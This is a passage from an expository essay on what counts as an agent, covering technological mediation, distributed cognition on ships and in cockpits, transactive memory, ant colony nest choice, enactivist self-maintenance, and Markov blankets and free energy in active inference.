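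The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek is more cautious about agency but thinks that things shape our moral choices. His main example in *Moralizing Technology* (2011) is the ultrasound scanner. A scan can show signs that a fetus may have Down's syndrome, which makes the fetus a possible patient and its parents people who have to decide whether to continue the pregnancy. Even refusing a scan becomes a decision. Verbeek calls this technological mediation, because the device comes between people and the world and affects what they perceive and do. He thinks that intentions and moral agency belong to people and technologies in combination, and he doesn't claim that the scanner has intentions by itself. The scanner also lacks norms of its own, since doctors decide which measurements are worrying. Like Malafouris, Verbeek changes what counts as the individual that acts, but he keeps the idea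 that acting involves goals and norms.

Places can make a difference in Latour's sense too. In 2017 New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person, with two people to speak for it, and called it an indivisible and living whole. The law reflects the view of the Māori tribes along the river, who regard it as an ancestor. A river is the source of its floods in the sense that the water comes from it, but it doesn't regulate when to flood as a bacterium regulates when to swim. It is harder to tell whether the river has norms. Its representatives have to promote its health, which suggests a standard that the river could fail to meet. If its health is just the health of its fish and plants, the norms belong to them. If the river system as a whole maintains itself, which takes more than making a difference to the people who live beside it, it may have norms of its own.

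### If the pair acts, who is responsible?

These authors could object that agency belongs to the relation between a person and a thing, so the bump, the wheel or the scanner shouldn't be tested separately. Latour argues that a man and a gun both change when he picks it up. The man may have meant only to frighten someone until the gun made killing easy. Latour concludes that the man and the gun do the killing together, so he rejects both "guns kill people" and "people kill people".

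This way of thinking helps to explain what neither partner would do alone. It also draws attention to people who are absent during the act. The engineers who designed a speed bump influence drivers for decades, and the designers of a scanner influence decisions about pregnancies they never hear of. Somebody who looked only at the parents' intentions would miss the designers' influence. Verbeek infers that designers have moral responsibilities for how their products will shape other people's choices.

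Counting the gun, or the man and gun together, as an agent causes problems when we have to decide who is responsible for a shooting. Latour says that the various actants share responsibility for an action. This is true if he means only that the gun was one of the causes, as were the bullet and the street lamp that lit the victim. But the gun doesn't deserve any of the blame, because it couldn't have recognised a reason not to fire. We can't blame the pair either, because it stops existing as soon as the man drops the gun. That leaves only the man to stand trial, and the gun's part in the shooting shouldn't shorten his sentence.

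Relational theorists can accept this if they separate contributing to an act from being the agent who did it. We can then list everything that made a difference and still ask who had the goal and could have responded to reasons against it. In the gun example, the agent is the man, and perhaps also whoever sold him the gun knowing what he planned. When Otto walks to 53rd Street, the agent is Otto, even if his notebook is part of him.

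Some outcomes have no such person behind them. A hospital may offer a scan to everyone until parents feel they can't refuse, although no doctor or designer wanted to pressure them. Mediation explains how this happened better than a search for somebody's bad intention would. But neither the scanner nor its relation to the parents can review the policy. The hospital can, if it is a group agent with procedures for noticing what its routines do to people.

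## Can thinking be spread across a crew or a colony?

Otto uses his notebook alone, but the crew of a ship or an aeroplane often share a mental task among themselves and their instruments. The study of such work is called distributed cognition. Researchers in this field ask what information the whole system holds and how it uses that information to reach a result, as psychologists usually do for one person. Their answers may show that a crew can think, but that alone wouldn't show that the crew is an agent, because an agent also has goals and acts on them.

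### Finding a ship's position

The classic study is *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), by the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, which describes navigation on a US Navy ship that he calls the *Palau*. Near land, a team of up to ten people works out the ship's position, usually every three minutes:

1. A member of the team announces the moment for the next readings.
2. Two sailors, one on each side of the ship, sight three landmarks and read the direction of each from a compass scale. These directions are called bearings.
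3. They report the bearings to a recorder on the bridge, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud.
4. A plotter sets each bearing on a protractor with a long arm and draws a line through the landmark on the chart.
5. The plotter takes the ship to be where the lines cross, and estimates where it will be at the next round so that the team can choose landmarks for it.

If a lighthouse is at a bearing of 40 degrees from the ship, the ship is somewhere on the line that leaves the lighthouse at 220 degrees. Two such lines fix the ship's position, and a third is a check on the other two. A one-degree error in the bearing of a lighthouse three nautical miles away shifts the line by about 97 metres at the ship, so the three lines usually form a small triangle instead of meeting at a point. A large triangle is a sign of a mistake.

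The sailor who sights the lighthouse doesn't learn where the ship is, and the plotter may never see the lighthouse. Other people, including the surveyors who made the chart and whoever designed the protractor, did much of the work before the ship left port. Hutchins treats all this as one computation, in which information passes from a compass scale into speech, then into the log, and finally into pencil lines. This lets him describe what happens inside and outside people's heads in the same terms. He also concludes that groups must have cognitive properties that we can't predict from those of their members, because so much depends on how the group is organised. In his computer simulations of communicating groups, for instance, more communication did not always help.

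One person can also find the ship's position on the open sea, where there is more time to take the bearings and plot them. Near land the team makes the work fast enough, but the result is of the same kind. The division of labour matters more when we want to explain a mistake. If the recorder mishears a digit, the ship may appear on the wrong side of a channel even though everyone else did their job perfectly, and we would have to follow the number from person to person to find out why.

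### What the cockpit remembers

Hutchins makes a similar claim about memory in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*. An airliner's wings can't hold it up at landing speed unless the crew extends panels called slats and flaps. If the crew extends them too late, the aircraft may stall, meaning its wings suddenly lose lift, but extending them too early lets the air strain the panels. The right speeds depend on the aircraft's weight, so the crew has to work them out on every flight and keep them at hand during the busy minutes before landing.

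Hutchins, who has sat in on more than a hundred flights, describes the procedure for the McDonnell Douglas MD-80. About half an hour before landing, the pilot who isn't flying reads the plane's weight, say 121,600 pounds, from a display and takes the card for 122,000 pounds from a booklet. He props the card up where both pilots can see it and reads its speeds aloud. Each pilot then slides four small markers (speed bugs) to 227, 177, 152 and 128 knots on the rim of his airspeed dial. Later, as the needle falls towards a marker, the flying pilot calls for the next flap setting and the other pilot moves the lever.

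Another marker shows the target speed for the final approach. Engineers made its base about ten knots wide so that it would be easy to find without hiding the scale. Pilots discovered that they could also use the width to check their speed without doing a subtraction, because the speed is within five knots of the target whenever the needle points to any part of the base.

Hutchins thinks the markers, called speed bugs, are part of how the cockpit remembers speeds, since the crew creates a record inside the system and later uses it to guide what they do. He disagrees with the usual description of the markers as memory aids. "Speed bugs do not help pilots remember speeds", he writes. The pilots' memories are no better with the markers, but they have less to remember, since they can see whether the needle is near a marker instead of recalling a number and comparing it with the scale.

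Hutchins is right that a complete theory of human memory wouldn't explain how the speeds survive until landing, because it would leave out the card and the dials. But Rupert's view that thinking relies on its surroundings without including them also fits the procedure. On that view, the pilots don't have to remember the speeds because they can see them when they need them. Using the markers also requires knowing which flap setting each one goes with, and that knowledge is in the pilots' heads. A later paper, *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)*, argues that Hutchins's account still falls short of describing the joint system of crew and cockpit.

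### Knowing who knows what

In some groups, people rely on one another to remember things. If the lights go out and you don't know where the candles are, you may know that your partner does. The psychologist Daniel Wegner called this transactive memory. Each member remembers certain things and has a rough idea of what the others remember, much as each computer in a network can keep a directory of files on the other machines. People update their idea of who knows what by agreeing, for example, that one of them will deal with the bills, or by noticing who took the phone call about Saturday's party.

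Wegner, Raymond and Erber (1991), in *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships*, tested the idea on 59 couples who had been dating for at least three months. They kept some couples together and paired other people with a stranger of the opposite sex. Each pair studied 64 sentences from seven categories, such as food, history and television, without talking, and expected a joint test. In some pairs, the experimenters told each person which categories to remember. After five minutes with a jigsaw puzzle, everyone wrote down alone the underlined words they could recall. The scores are the average number of words that at least one member of a pair got right:

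| | No categories assigned | Categories assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Couples | 31.40 | 23.75 |
| Strangers | 27.64 | 30.14 |

Without assigned categories, the couples remembered more than the strangers, though the difference was only just significant (p < 0.05 on a one-tailed test). When the experimenter assigned each partner categories to learn, the strangers clearly remembered more. Wegner and his co-authors suggest that the couples already had an unspoken division of labour and the new one interfered with it. If he always leaves history to her and the experimenter assigns it to him, he may still leave it to her out of habit, and the history sentences may go unlearned.

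The pair's total therefore depends on how the two memories fit together. But nobody spoke while studying and everybody took the test alone, so the experiment shows how couples divide up learning, not whether they can retrieve a memory together that neither could retrieve alone. His habit of leaving history to her is also in his own head. *Transactive memory in small intimate groups*, a 2018 review, lists measuring genuine emergence as one of the two main challenges for Wegner's theory.

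In *Group Versus Individual Training and Group-Performance*, Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) taught people to assemble transistor radios, either in groups or individually, and tested them a week later. Lewis and Herndon (2011) report that the groups trained together remembered more about the task, coordinated better and did a better job, and they credit this to transactive memory. Later studies in laboratories and workplaces have consistently linked transactive memory to good performance.

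### Ants that choose badly in colonies that don't

Three judges with consistent views can give a court inconsistent ones, and something like the reverse happens in ants of the genus *Temnothorax*. These ants live in cavities as small as an acorn and often have to move. *Information Certainty Determines Social and Private Information Use in Ants* explains how they choose a new nest. A scout that finds a suitable site leads nestmates there, who inspect it themselves and may recruit others. Ants recruit faster to better sites, so better sites fill faster. Once enough ants are inside a site, they start carrying the rest of the colony there.

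Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* reports that Susan Edwards and Stephen Pratt found decoys did not change ant colonies' choices between two nests. They tested 26 colonies on nests that proved about equally popular. Nest A was darker inside and nest B had a smaller entrance, both features these ants like. A decoy might resemble B but be even brighter inside. People and other animals often react to such a decoy by favouring B, because it looks good by comparison. Economists call this irrational, since a worse third option gives us no reason to change our minds about the other two.

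Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, then gave the same kind of choice to isolated ants. Isolated ants changed their preference between the two nests after encountering an unattractive decoy, but whole colonies did not. This is probably because a lone ant has to visit and compare the nests herself, while most ants in a colony know only one nest. According to *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options*, a model in which each ant accepts or rejects a nest by a fixed threshold is enough to reproduce the colonies' behaviour.

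Colonies also seem to spend their time more sensibly. *Rational time investment during collective decision making in Temnothorax ants* (Sasaki, Stott and Pratt, 2019) found that when two nests were similar, and little depended on the choice, lone ants took longer to move but colonies moved faster. In another experiment, described in National Geographic's *Madness of Crowds*, ants chose between a dark nest and one whose brightness the researchers could adjust. Colonies did better than lone ants when the difference was slight, but worse when it was obvious.

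Predicting a colony's choice from tests on single ants would therefore give the wrong answer, and treating the colony as one chooser with stable preferences would work better. By the predictive test, that is some evidence that the colony is an agent. It doesn't show that the colony has a faculty for comparing nests, because an ant among her nestmates has a different task from an ant alone. Someone who knew how ants behave inside a colony could predict its choice without referring to the colony's preferences.

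### Does the group do the thinking?

Georg Theiner, Colin Allen and Robert Goldstone defended group cognition in 2010 by asking whether groups have particular capacities, such as memory or problem-solving, rather than what makes anything cognitive in general. They used William Wimsatt's test, which counts a property of a whole as aggregative if it stays the same when we rearrange the parts or swap them for similar ones. The weight of a heap of stones is aggregative, but the recall of Wegner's couples changed when he exchanged the partners, so it is emergent by Wimsatt's standard. Theiner developed this view of couples and work groups further in *Transactive Memory Systems* (2013).

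Many things that don't think are emergent in this sense, though. A bicycle, for example, rolls only if its parts are in the right places. The test shows only that organisation matters, so the claim that an organised group remembers has to rest on how its organisation stores information and retrieves it when someone needs it.

In *Transactive Memory Reconstructed*, Huebner defines a cognitive system as an integrated network of mechanisms that solves some cognitive task. Whether such a network ever includes more than one person is, for him, an empirical question. He thinks it sometimes does, when people who know each other well reconstruct a shared past. One person might remember the rain, which reminds the other of the café, which reminds the first of the name of the street. He does not think it happens when we look things up on the internet. He also admits that an individualist can resist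 many apparent cases. For example, actors in early modern England performed in as many as five different plays a week, and relied on the layout of the theatre and on one another for cues, but an individualist can still say that each actor's brain did all the remembering and merely responded to the cues.

Rupert objects that we don't need group mental states to explain anything. Suppose we say that the *Palau* turned because the navigation team believed it was too close to the rocks. The helmsman turned the wheel because an officer ordered it, and the officer ordered it because the plotter, who had seen where the lines crossed, warned him. We can explain each step by what somebody perceived, believed or said, together with marks on paper. A further belief, held by the team, would add nothing to the explanation, and we shouldn't believe in mental states that we don't need to explain anything.

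Defenders can reply, as realists about companies do, that the team's belief explains something the list of steps misses. The ship would still have turned if another sailor had taken the bearings or if the warning had come by telephone. Rupert can accept that such summaries are useful, but he doubts that they describe a mind. He ties cognition to a lasting, integrated set of mechanisms that contribute to many kinds of task, as a person's perception, memory and language do. Huebner accepts a network that solves one particular task, and much of the disagreement comes from this difference. A navigation team passes Huebner's test more easily than Rupert's, because all it does together is navigate.

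### Thinking without a further agent

Ronald Giere, a philosopher of science, accepts Hutchins's view that cognition can spread across people and instruments, but denies that this creates a new agent. *Computation and Agency in Scientific Cognition* discusses the Hubble Space Telescope, which produces knowledge about distant galaxies with the help of mirrors, detectors, computers and many people. Giere calls this distributed cognition, but sees no need to add a distributed mind, a distributed consciousness, or any distributed knowledge beyond the ordinary collective kind, as when we say that astronomers know how far away a galaxy is. He concludes that the agency in the system "remains simply human agency".

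*Science as socially distributed cognition* contrasts Giere's cautious reading of Hutchins with a more radical one. The cautious reading keeps everything Hutchins observed. We can still follow a bearing from the compass to the chart and explain why a certain layout of dials prevents mistakes. Giere also rejects the parity principle, so he doesn't have to treat an instrument as part of a mind whenever it does what a brain might have done. In *Distributed Cognition as Human Centered although not Human Bound*, he argues that scientific cognition extends beyond human beings but remains centred on them.

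Giere's view also avoids a problem about where an agent ends. Astronomers sometimes use a cluster of galaxies as a lens, because its gravity bends and magnifies the light of whatever lies behind it. The cluster is arguably part of the process that produces the image, so if cognition and agency went together, part of an agent would apparently lie billions of light years away. On Giere's view, the only agents are people on earth, who can tell us what they were trying to do.

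Giere also gives the natural answer about responsibility. When the Hubble went into orbit in 1990, its main mirror had the wrong shape. Investigators traced the fault to a measuring device that workers at the manufacturer had assembled incorrectly, and nobody blamed the telescope. But the investigators also criticised the manufacturer for ignoring signs of trouble, and NASA for poor supervision. List and Pettit would call both the firm and the agency group agents. Giere has good reason to say that sharing out the thinking doesn't create an agent, but the claim that only human beings are agents needs a separate argument, which the telescope example doesn't provide.

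### What the navigators would need

The navigation team only partly fits the definition of an intentional agent. It represents the ship's position well, on a chart that it keeps up to date. Its claim to have goals is weaker, because the navy decides what it must find out and how often. It also does little to act on its surroundings, because other people steer. The ship's whole crew fits the definition better, since it includes a captain with a destination and a helmsman who can turn the wheel. Within that larger system, the navigators' work is rather like perception.

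The team is flexible in one respect. Hutchins watched it adapt when an engineering breakdown disabled the main compass as the ship entered a harbour. The sailors could still measure the angle between the bow and a landmark, but now somebody had to convert it:

true bearing = angle from the bow + magnetic compass heading + deviation + variation

Deviation corrects for the effect of the ship's own metal on the compass, and variation for the difference between magnetic and true north. After a chaotic start, the team settled into a stable way of sharing the arithmetic. Hutchins found that much of this arrangement was unplanned and came about as each member adjusted to what the others were doing. The team was flexible about how to do this one job, but if the harbour had closed, it would have had no procedure for deciding where else to go.

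Pettit counts an ant colony as an agent because it has more of what the team lacks. It looks for food as well as nests, nobody outside gives it these goals, and it carries itself to the nest it has chosen. Human navigators could also come to count as an agent, in a different way. Suppose they leave the navy and start a firm that guides ships into port. They decide together which contracts to take, refuse to work in thick fog, train recruits, and agree on how to choose a new line of business if the port's trade dries up. They still pass bearings from compass to log to chart as before, but the firm has goals that no outsider sets and a way of pursuing them across different tasks.

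By List and Pettit's standards, the firm is a group agent. Giere could still insist that only the partners are agents, but he would then be disagreeing with List and Pettit about firms, and how the partners divide the navigation wouldn't help settle that. If the partners later bought satellite receivers and stopped taking bearings, most of their shared thinking would disappear, but the firm would continue to choose its contracts.

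## Does an agent have to maintain itself?

The navigators' firm depends on its partners, but also on the ships that hire it, the shop that sells it fuel and the courts that enforce its contracts. If the firm is an agent, something has to determine which of these are part of it and which are its surroundings. An agent should be a unit whether or not anyone treats it as one, unlike a desk and its papers, whose boundary we can draw wherever we like.

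Physical cohesion is enough to make a stone a unit. If you kick it, all of it moves and the ground stays where it is. But an animal constantly replaces its matter, and a firm's members may be scattered across a town. Enactivists, who hold that minds depend on the way living bodies organise themselves, think agents distinguish themselves from their surroundings by what they do to maintain themselves.

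### Processes that keep one another going

Di Paolo and Thompson (2012), in *The Enactive Approach*, describe how a scientist could find such a unit. She picks some processes, interferes with each, and watches what happens to the others. If she turns a thermostat down, the room settles at a lower temperature. If she unplugs the air conditioner, nothing regulates the temperature any more, so the air conditioner's running is an enabling condition of the regulation. Whenever stopping one process also stops another, she draws an arrow from the process she stopped to the other one. Suppose she finds this pattern:

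A → B → C → A

The ring is operationally closed, because each process in it enables another and depends on another. In a cell, the membrane holds in the chemicals that certain reactions need, and the cell's reactions produce the components that repair the membrane. The scientist chose which processes to study, and she could have missed the ring by ignoring the membrane, but she didn't choose which processes enable which. This is how Di Paolo and Thompson hope to find boundaries that don't depend on an observer.

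A closed network can still need things from outside. A plant needs sunlight to photosynthesise, but the sun doesn't depend on the plant, so the sun is an enabling condition for the plant and not a part of it.

Taken literally, the definition is too loose, because it would count two bacteria on different continents as one closed network. Each process in either bacterium enables and depends on others in the same bacterium, so the two sets of processes together meet the definition. We can fix this by also requiring that each process in the network enable every other, directly or through other processes.

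Closure can also be trivial. The parts of a crystal hold one another in place, but once the crystal has formed, it lasts without doing anything. Di Paolo and Thompson therefore add precariousness, which means that each process would stop or run down without the rest of the network. A closed network isn't necessarily precarious, because outside support may keep its processes going. If a machine could keep a patient's blood circulating whatever the rest of her body did, her circulation would no longer be precarious. They call a system autonomous if it is both operationally closed and precarious.

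### A painting firm and a reading group

*What kinds of groups are group agents?*, a 2022 paper in the journal *Synthese*, applies this definition to groups. John and Jane agree to paint their house together. If John hurts himself, Jane can carry on painting, so they don't form a closed network. But suppose they start a house-painting firm, in which John finds the work and Jane does it. With a few details added, the firm has three main processes:

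| Process | What it needs from the firm | What it needs from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Booking jobs | money for advertisements and wages | people who want their houses painted |
| Painting | booked jobs | paint makers, dry weather |
| Collecting and paying out money | finished houses | banks, contract law |

If John stops booking jobs, Jane has nothing to paint. If she stops painting, no money comes in, and soon they can't pay for advertisements. The firm could replace either of them, because the ring consists of roles rather than particular people. Whether it would then be the same firm is a question about persistence. But if John leaves and Jane takes over his work, the group agent is gone, and Jane is just one person earning money from her skills.

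According to the paper, a business needs customers but doesn't contain them, though this isn't clear-cut. A householder wants her walls painted whether or not a particular firm exists, but she pays its bill only because it did the work, and her payment keeps the firm going. Her paying is therefore on the ring even if she isn't a member of the firm. The paper also lists students among the things that a university's other processes sustain and rely on, even though students, like customers, often pay for a service. The test identifies which processes belong to an organisation, so we need another criterion, such as who takes instructions from it, to decide which people do.

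Suppliers cause a similar problem. If a shop sells paint only to this firm, and the firm can't get paint elsewhere, each keeps the other going. Di Paolo and Thompson accept that a closed network may turn out to be larger than it first seemed. If we always chose the largest one, the firm would include its suppliers, their suppliers and much of the economy. The scientist doesn't choose where the arrows go, but she apparently still has to choose among the many closed networks they form.

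Whether the firm is precarious also depends on what we say would run down. Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility, so calling something precarious can mean more than one thing. The firm is clearly fragile as a whole. But if it closes, Jane can paint for someone else, so its processes are fragile only if we describe them as painting for this firm rather than simply as painting.

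The paper treats a reading group as a mere collection of people with a shared intention. This seems right if the others would go on meeting after somebody left. But suppose Ann comes only because Ben does, Ben only because Carol does, and Carol only because Ann does. Their attendance forms a ring, so if one of them stops coming, the others will too. Unlike the first group, this one is closed and precarious, yet it seems no more of an agent.

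The paper counts the strangers who form a chain to reach a swimmer as a group agent because the chain relies on all of them. Pettit disagrees because the strangers have no procedure for making other plans. The chain may not pass even the closure test, since dependence seems to run along it in one direction and not in a loop. The person in the deepest water depends on those nearer the shore, but the person standing on the sand would keep his footing if everyone else let go.

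### Unity through rationality or shared reasons

Other philosophers look for a group's unity in its thinking. Carol Rovane holds that an individual agent exists wherever there is a commitment to the norms of individual rationality. These norms require an agent to resolve conflicts among its beliefs, accept what its beliefs imply, and rank its preferences consistently, so that if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it also prefers X to Z. On her view, a group of people who are jointly committed to these norms is an agent, and it lasts as long as the commitment does.

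The *Synthese* paper objects that commitment doesn't distinguish members from people who merely take an interest. A citizen who urges her friends to vote for a party may be as committed to it as its officials are. Rovane could answer that the citizen doesn't help work out the party's position. The paper also objects that plants and amoebae act without beliefs. That is a good reason not to require every agent to be rational, but Rovane could still be right about intentional agents.

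Tuomela bases unity on authoritative group reasons. The members accept the group's ethos, meaning its central goals and standards, and act together because of it. This explains how the same people can form several groups, as John and Jane would if they had a painting team, a book club and a band, each with its own ethos. But in a large organisation, many people know too little about its goals to accept them. The philosopher Hans Jonas pointed out that we can divide a purpose into tasks so small that the people doing them don't know what they are for, and that machines can do some of these tasks. A website that places its company's advertisements accepts no ethos, but it may help to keep the company going as much as any employee does. Its work is part of the company under the closure test, but not under Tuomela's account.

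The closure test also has a weakness. Suppose a university's law and medical schools need each other's fees to survive, but contradict each other in public and never try to agree. By the closure test they are parts of one unit, while Rovane would presumably find two agents. Her answer seems better for working out whose views the schools express, and the closure test is more useful for predicting what would collapse if the medical school closed.

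### Flames, meadows and markets

A candle flame, a meadow of clover and bees, and a street market all seem to be closed and precarious, but few people would call any of them an agent. The flame's heat turns wax into vapour, which burns and produces more heat, and if any of these processes stops, so do the others. The bees live on the clover, which can't set seed without them. Traders come to the market because shoppers do, and shoppers come because traders do.

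Stapleton and Froese (2016), in *The Enactive Philosophy of Embodiment*, suggest that a cell produces new components, while a dust devil presumably only rearranges existing ones, though they admit that the distinction is not quite so simple. A flame also produces new substances, so this distinction doesn't clearly exclude it.

The enactivists' main reply is that closure and precariousness establish only individuality. An agent must also be the source of some of its exchanges with its surroundings (interactional asymmetry), and these must be able to succeed or fail by its own norms (normativity). Barandiaran and colleagues combine the conditions by defining agency as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its coupling with its environment and thereby helps to sustain itself. "Adaptively" means that the system detects whether its situation is getting better or worse for its survival,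 and changes what it does before it is too late. A bacterium that is running out of food does this when it swims elsewhere, unlike a flame that is using up the air in a jar.

This deals fairly well with the market. When flour runs short, its price rises, traders bring more, and the market survives. But the traders are responding to their own profits, so they would abandon the square if they could earn more in the next town. A company that managed the market and cut rents whenever stalls stood empty would be regulating it in the required sense. In the meadow, the bees look for food and the clover turns its leaves, but apparently nothing responds to how the meadow as a whole is doing.

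The reading group is a harder case. Suppose Carol telephones the others whenever attendance drops, so that the group survives. It is unclear whether the group is regulating itself or only Carol is regulating it. Stapleton and Froese say that an agent's regulation must come from the whole, not from a subsystem poorly connected to the rest. In a human group, members always carry out the regulation, so we would need an account of when their acts count as the group's, such as one based on the procedures that French and Pettit describe.

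Another doubt concerns normativity. *Living systems* compares two views on whether we need to speak of purposes and values to understand living things. The biologist Humberto Maturana, who developed the theory of self-producing systems with Francisco Varela, thought we do not. On his view, a bacterium that does not reach its food simply stops existing, and we are the ones who call this a failure. Enactivists reply that the bacterium's own existence depends on the outcome. This makes survival a natural standard for bacteria, but a less suitable one for groups. A campaign to save a theatre may dissolve itself as soon as it succeeds, and it would be odd to say that it had failed by its own standard.

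### A court that others pay for

If the enactive conditions are necessary for agency, they may also exclude too much. A court doesn't earn its money or choose its judges, though relying on outside money doesn't by itself disqualify it, since a plant relies on sunlight it doesn't produce. But suppose the state pays everyone separately, so that the clerks would keep filing papers if the judges stopped sitting, and the judges would keep hearing urgent cases without the clerks. Neither process would then be precarious, because outside support alone would keep it going. The court would therefore fail the enactive conditions, even though its judges could still combine their findings into a consistent view and order a defendant to pay.

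An enactivist could say that the real agent is the state, whose taxes, police and courts sustain one another. This is plausible for a national court, but less so for a panel that two governments set up and fund to settle their disputes. The panel belongs to neither state and can reach conclusions that both dislike.

Robots raise the same problem. Stapleton and Froese argue that an ordinary laboratory robot isn't an individual, because we could just as well treat the swarm it belongs to, or the robot and its surroundings, as the system. They also think that counting a robotic vacuum cleaner as an agent would make the concept useless. Yet some vacuum cleaners drive back to their charger when the battery is low. Driving and charging make each other possible, so they form a precarious ring, and the machine regulates how its surroundings affect it in order to keep running. An enactivist can reply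 that its motor and casing would last for years in a cupboard without any of this activity, but some bacteria also survive for years as spores in which hardly anything happens. A better reply is that the vacuum cleaner, unlike the bacterium, didn't make its own parts.

Some enactivists are stricter. Stapleton and Froese hold that a genuine agent must have a biological body, even if a distributed one, and that this body must be "affectively lived", meaning roughly that it must feel like something. They recognise in *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?* that giving biology this much weight may make us doubt that collectives or artificial systems can be agents at all. A company is more likely to count as an agent under Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, which doesn't require life.

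It seems better not to require self-maintenance for all agency. Self-maintenance explains how a system can have a goal that nobody gave it, which matters for understanding bacteria and perhaps companies. But the panel forms views and acts on them, and the vacuum cleaner steers towards its charger and can miss it. Denying that they act requires assuming that an agent's goals must arise from keeping itself in existence, which is the claim in dispute.

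### Replacing the parts in time

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, base agency on closure too, but they ask for closure among constraints, not just among processes. A constraint is a fairly stable structure that channels a faster process, as an enzyme channels a chemical reaction. Constraints wear out, so the system has to rebuild them before they fail. A flame doesn't make or repair its wick, which gives us a clearer reason to exclude it. López-Díaz and Gershenson distinguish four conditions:

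- Autonomy: the system regenerates the constraints it needs, while taking in matter and energy from outside.
- Goal-directedness: it tends to stay in, or return to, states in which it can continue.
- Agency: it uses an internal organisation that it built and maintains itself to adjust its dealings with the environment in the light of possible futures.
- Open-endedness: it can change what it is able to detect and do.

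To be an agent, a system has to detect differences that matter to it (measurement) and act on them (control). A thermostat does both, but people supplied its sensor, switch and target temperature. A cell makes its own receptors. It also reads its genes with machinery that those genes help to build, which is called semantic closure. A company might have something similar if its rules include a procedure for appointing the people who interpret them.

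López-Díaz and Gershenson start with a diagram of a cell that makes and assembles its own parts and responds to signals, then delete relations from it to find out what each condition requires. If they delete the link from signals to responses, the cell still maintains itself but is no longer an agent. Deleting nearly everything leaves only a reaction that turns A into B. They don't regard this as the order in which agency evolved, since a real system may have some of these features without the others.

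They also propose ways of measuring the features. One is a semantic closure index, for which they use "interpreter" to mean anything that connects a signal with its effects:

SCI = Σ W(i) × internal(i) × functional(i) / Σ W(i)

Here W(i) is how much interpreter i matters to the system's survival. The value of internal(i) is 1 if the system produces or maintains i, and functional(i) is 1 if disturbing i disrupts the link between measuring and acting. Each is otherwise 0. Suppose the painting firm relies on John's estimates of what a job will cost (weight 5), a bookkeeper who stops purchases when money is short (3) and a weather app (2). If all three are functional and only the app comes from outside, the score is 8/10 = 0.8. If we decide that John's skill comes from the college that trained him, the score drops to 0.3. López-Díaz and Gershenson accept that any claim about closure is a hypothesis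 about a chosen phenomenon at a chosen scale, and they prefer a profile of evidence to a single number.

There are two proposed tests for anticipation. First, adding the system's internal states to our model should improve our predictions of whether it will survive. Second, disrupting those states should make its actions less successful, even after we allow for any general damage the disruption causes. We need both tests because a state might help us predict survival without influencing what the system does.

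The theory's five proof-of-concept cases are artificial vesicles that reproduce, a slime mould, small robots built from living cells, multicellular collectives and nervous systems. López-Díaz and Gershenson predict that the vesicles will score low on semantic closure and anticipation, although they grow and multiply. They also predict that sensing and acting will be closely linked in the slime mould, which has no nervous system. They report no measurements for either prediction. The theory thus separates reproduction from agency, and it could turn out to be wrong, because if the vesicles scored as strong agents, its measures would be too permissive.

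López-Díaz and Gershenson leave most of the entries for social groups in their comparison as question marks. They point out that a factory can build robots without being autonomous itself, and that memory, planning and coordinated control don't make a city or an institution an agent unless it also has closure at its own scale. Under this requirement, the painting firm would have to keep money coming in and also find and train a new estimator before John retires.

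## What does active inference count as an agent?

Enactivists look for an agent's boundary by asking which processes keep one another going, whereas proponents of active inference look for it in statistical relationships between variables. Active inference, developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, models perception and action as ways of reducing one quantity, free energy, under a model of the world. It rests on the free energy principle, which holds that anything that stays distinct from its surroundings will behave as if it were inferring what they are like. If that is right, we might be able to find agents by studying which variables carry information about which others.

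### A boundary made of probabilities

Suppose that two rooms share a wall without doors or windows. Let μ be the temperature of the left room, b that of the wall and η that of the right room, each measured as a departure from its average. When one room is warmer than usual, the other tends to be warmer too, because heat passes through the wall. But if we already know the wall's temperature, measuring the left room may tell us nothing more about the right one. The wall is then a Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once we know them, makes what is inside statistically independent of what is outside:

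p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) p(η | b)

The bar means "given". To check the condition with numbers, suppose that the three temperatures have a joint Gaussian distribution with this precision matrix:

| | μ | b | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| b | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| η | 0 | −1 | 2 |

We get this matrix if each room exchanges heat with the wall at the same rate, all three lose heat to the outdoors at that rate too, and random disturbances of equal size affect all three. Inverting it gives the covariances, which measure how the temperatures vary together. The wall has a variance of 1/2 and a covariance of 1/4 with each room, and the two rooms have a covariance of 1/8. Once we know the wall's temperature, the covariance left between the rooms is

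1/8 − (1/4 × 1/4) ÷ 1/2 = 0

For Gaussian variables, zero covariance means independence, so the wall is a blanket. The zeros in the corners of the matrix show the same thing, since a zero there means two variables are independent given all the others.

*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) divides the blanket into sensory states and active states. Of these, the outside can directly affect only the sensory states, and the inside only the active states. *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics* gives the brain as an example, with sense receptors and muscles as its blanket. To apply the division to the wall, we would have to record its two faces separately. If we treat the left room as the inside, the right face is sensory and the left face is active.

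### Free energy

Something behind a blanket has no direct access to what lies outside, so it has to rely on the blanket. Let q(η) be a probability distribution over external states, which we can think of as a guess about them. Slightly simplified, its variational free energy is

F = KL[q(η) ‖ p(η)] − E_q[ln p(b | η)]

KL measures how far one distribution is from another, and is zero only if they are the same. The first term is called complexity, because it measures how far the guess departs from p(η), the probabilities before we consider the blanket. The second is accuracy, which is high if the guess makes the actual state of the blanket likely. (E_q means the average under q.) We can also write the same quantity as

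F = KL[q(η) ‖ p(η | b)] − ln p(b)

Here KL measures how far the guess is from the posterior, the correct probabilities given the blanket. The last term, −ln p(b), is the surprisal, which is large when the blanket is in an improbable state. Free energy can therefore fall when the guess moves closer to the posterior, which corresponds to perception, or when the blanket moves into a more probable state, which corresponds to action.

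If the wall is 2 degrees warmer than usual, the posterior for the right room has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1/2. For a guess with the same variance and a mean of m,

F = (m − 1)² + 4.57

The best guess is m = 1, which lowers F to 4.57. If somebody then cools the wall to its average temperature, the lowest possible F drops to 0.57.

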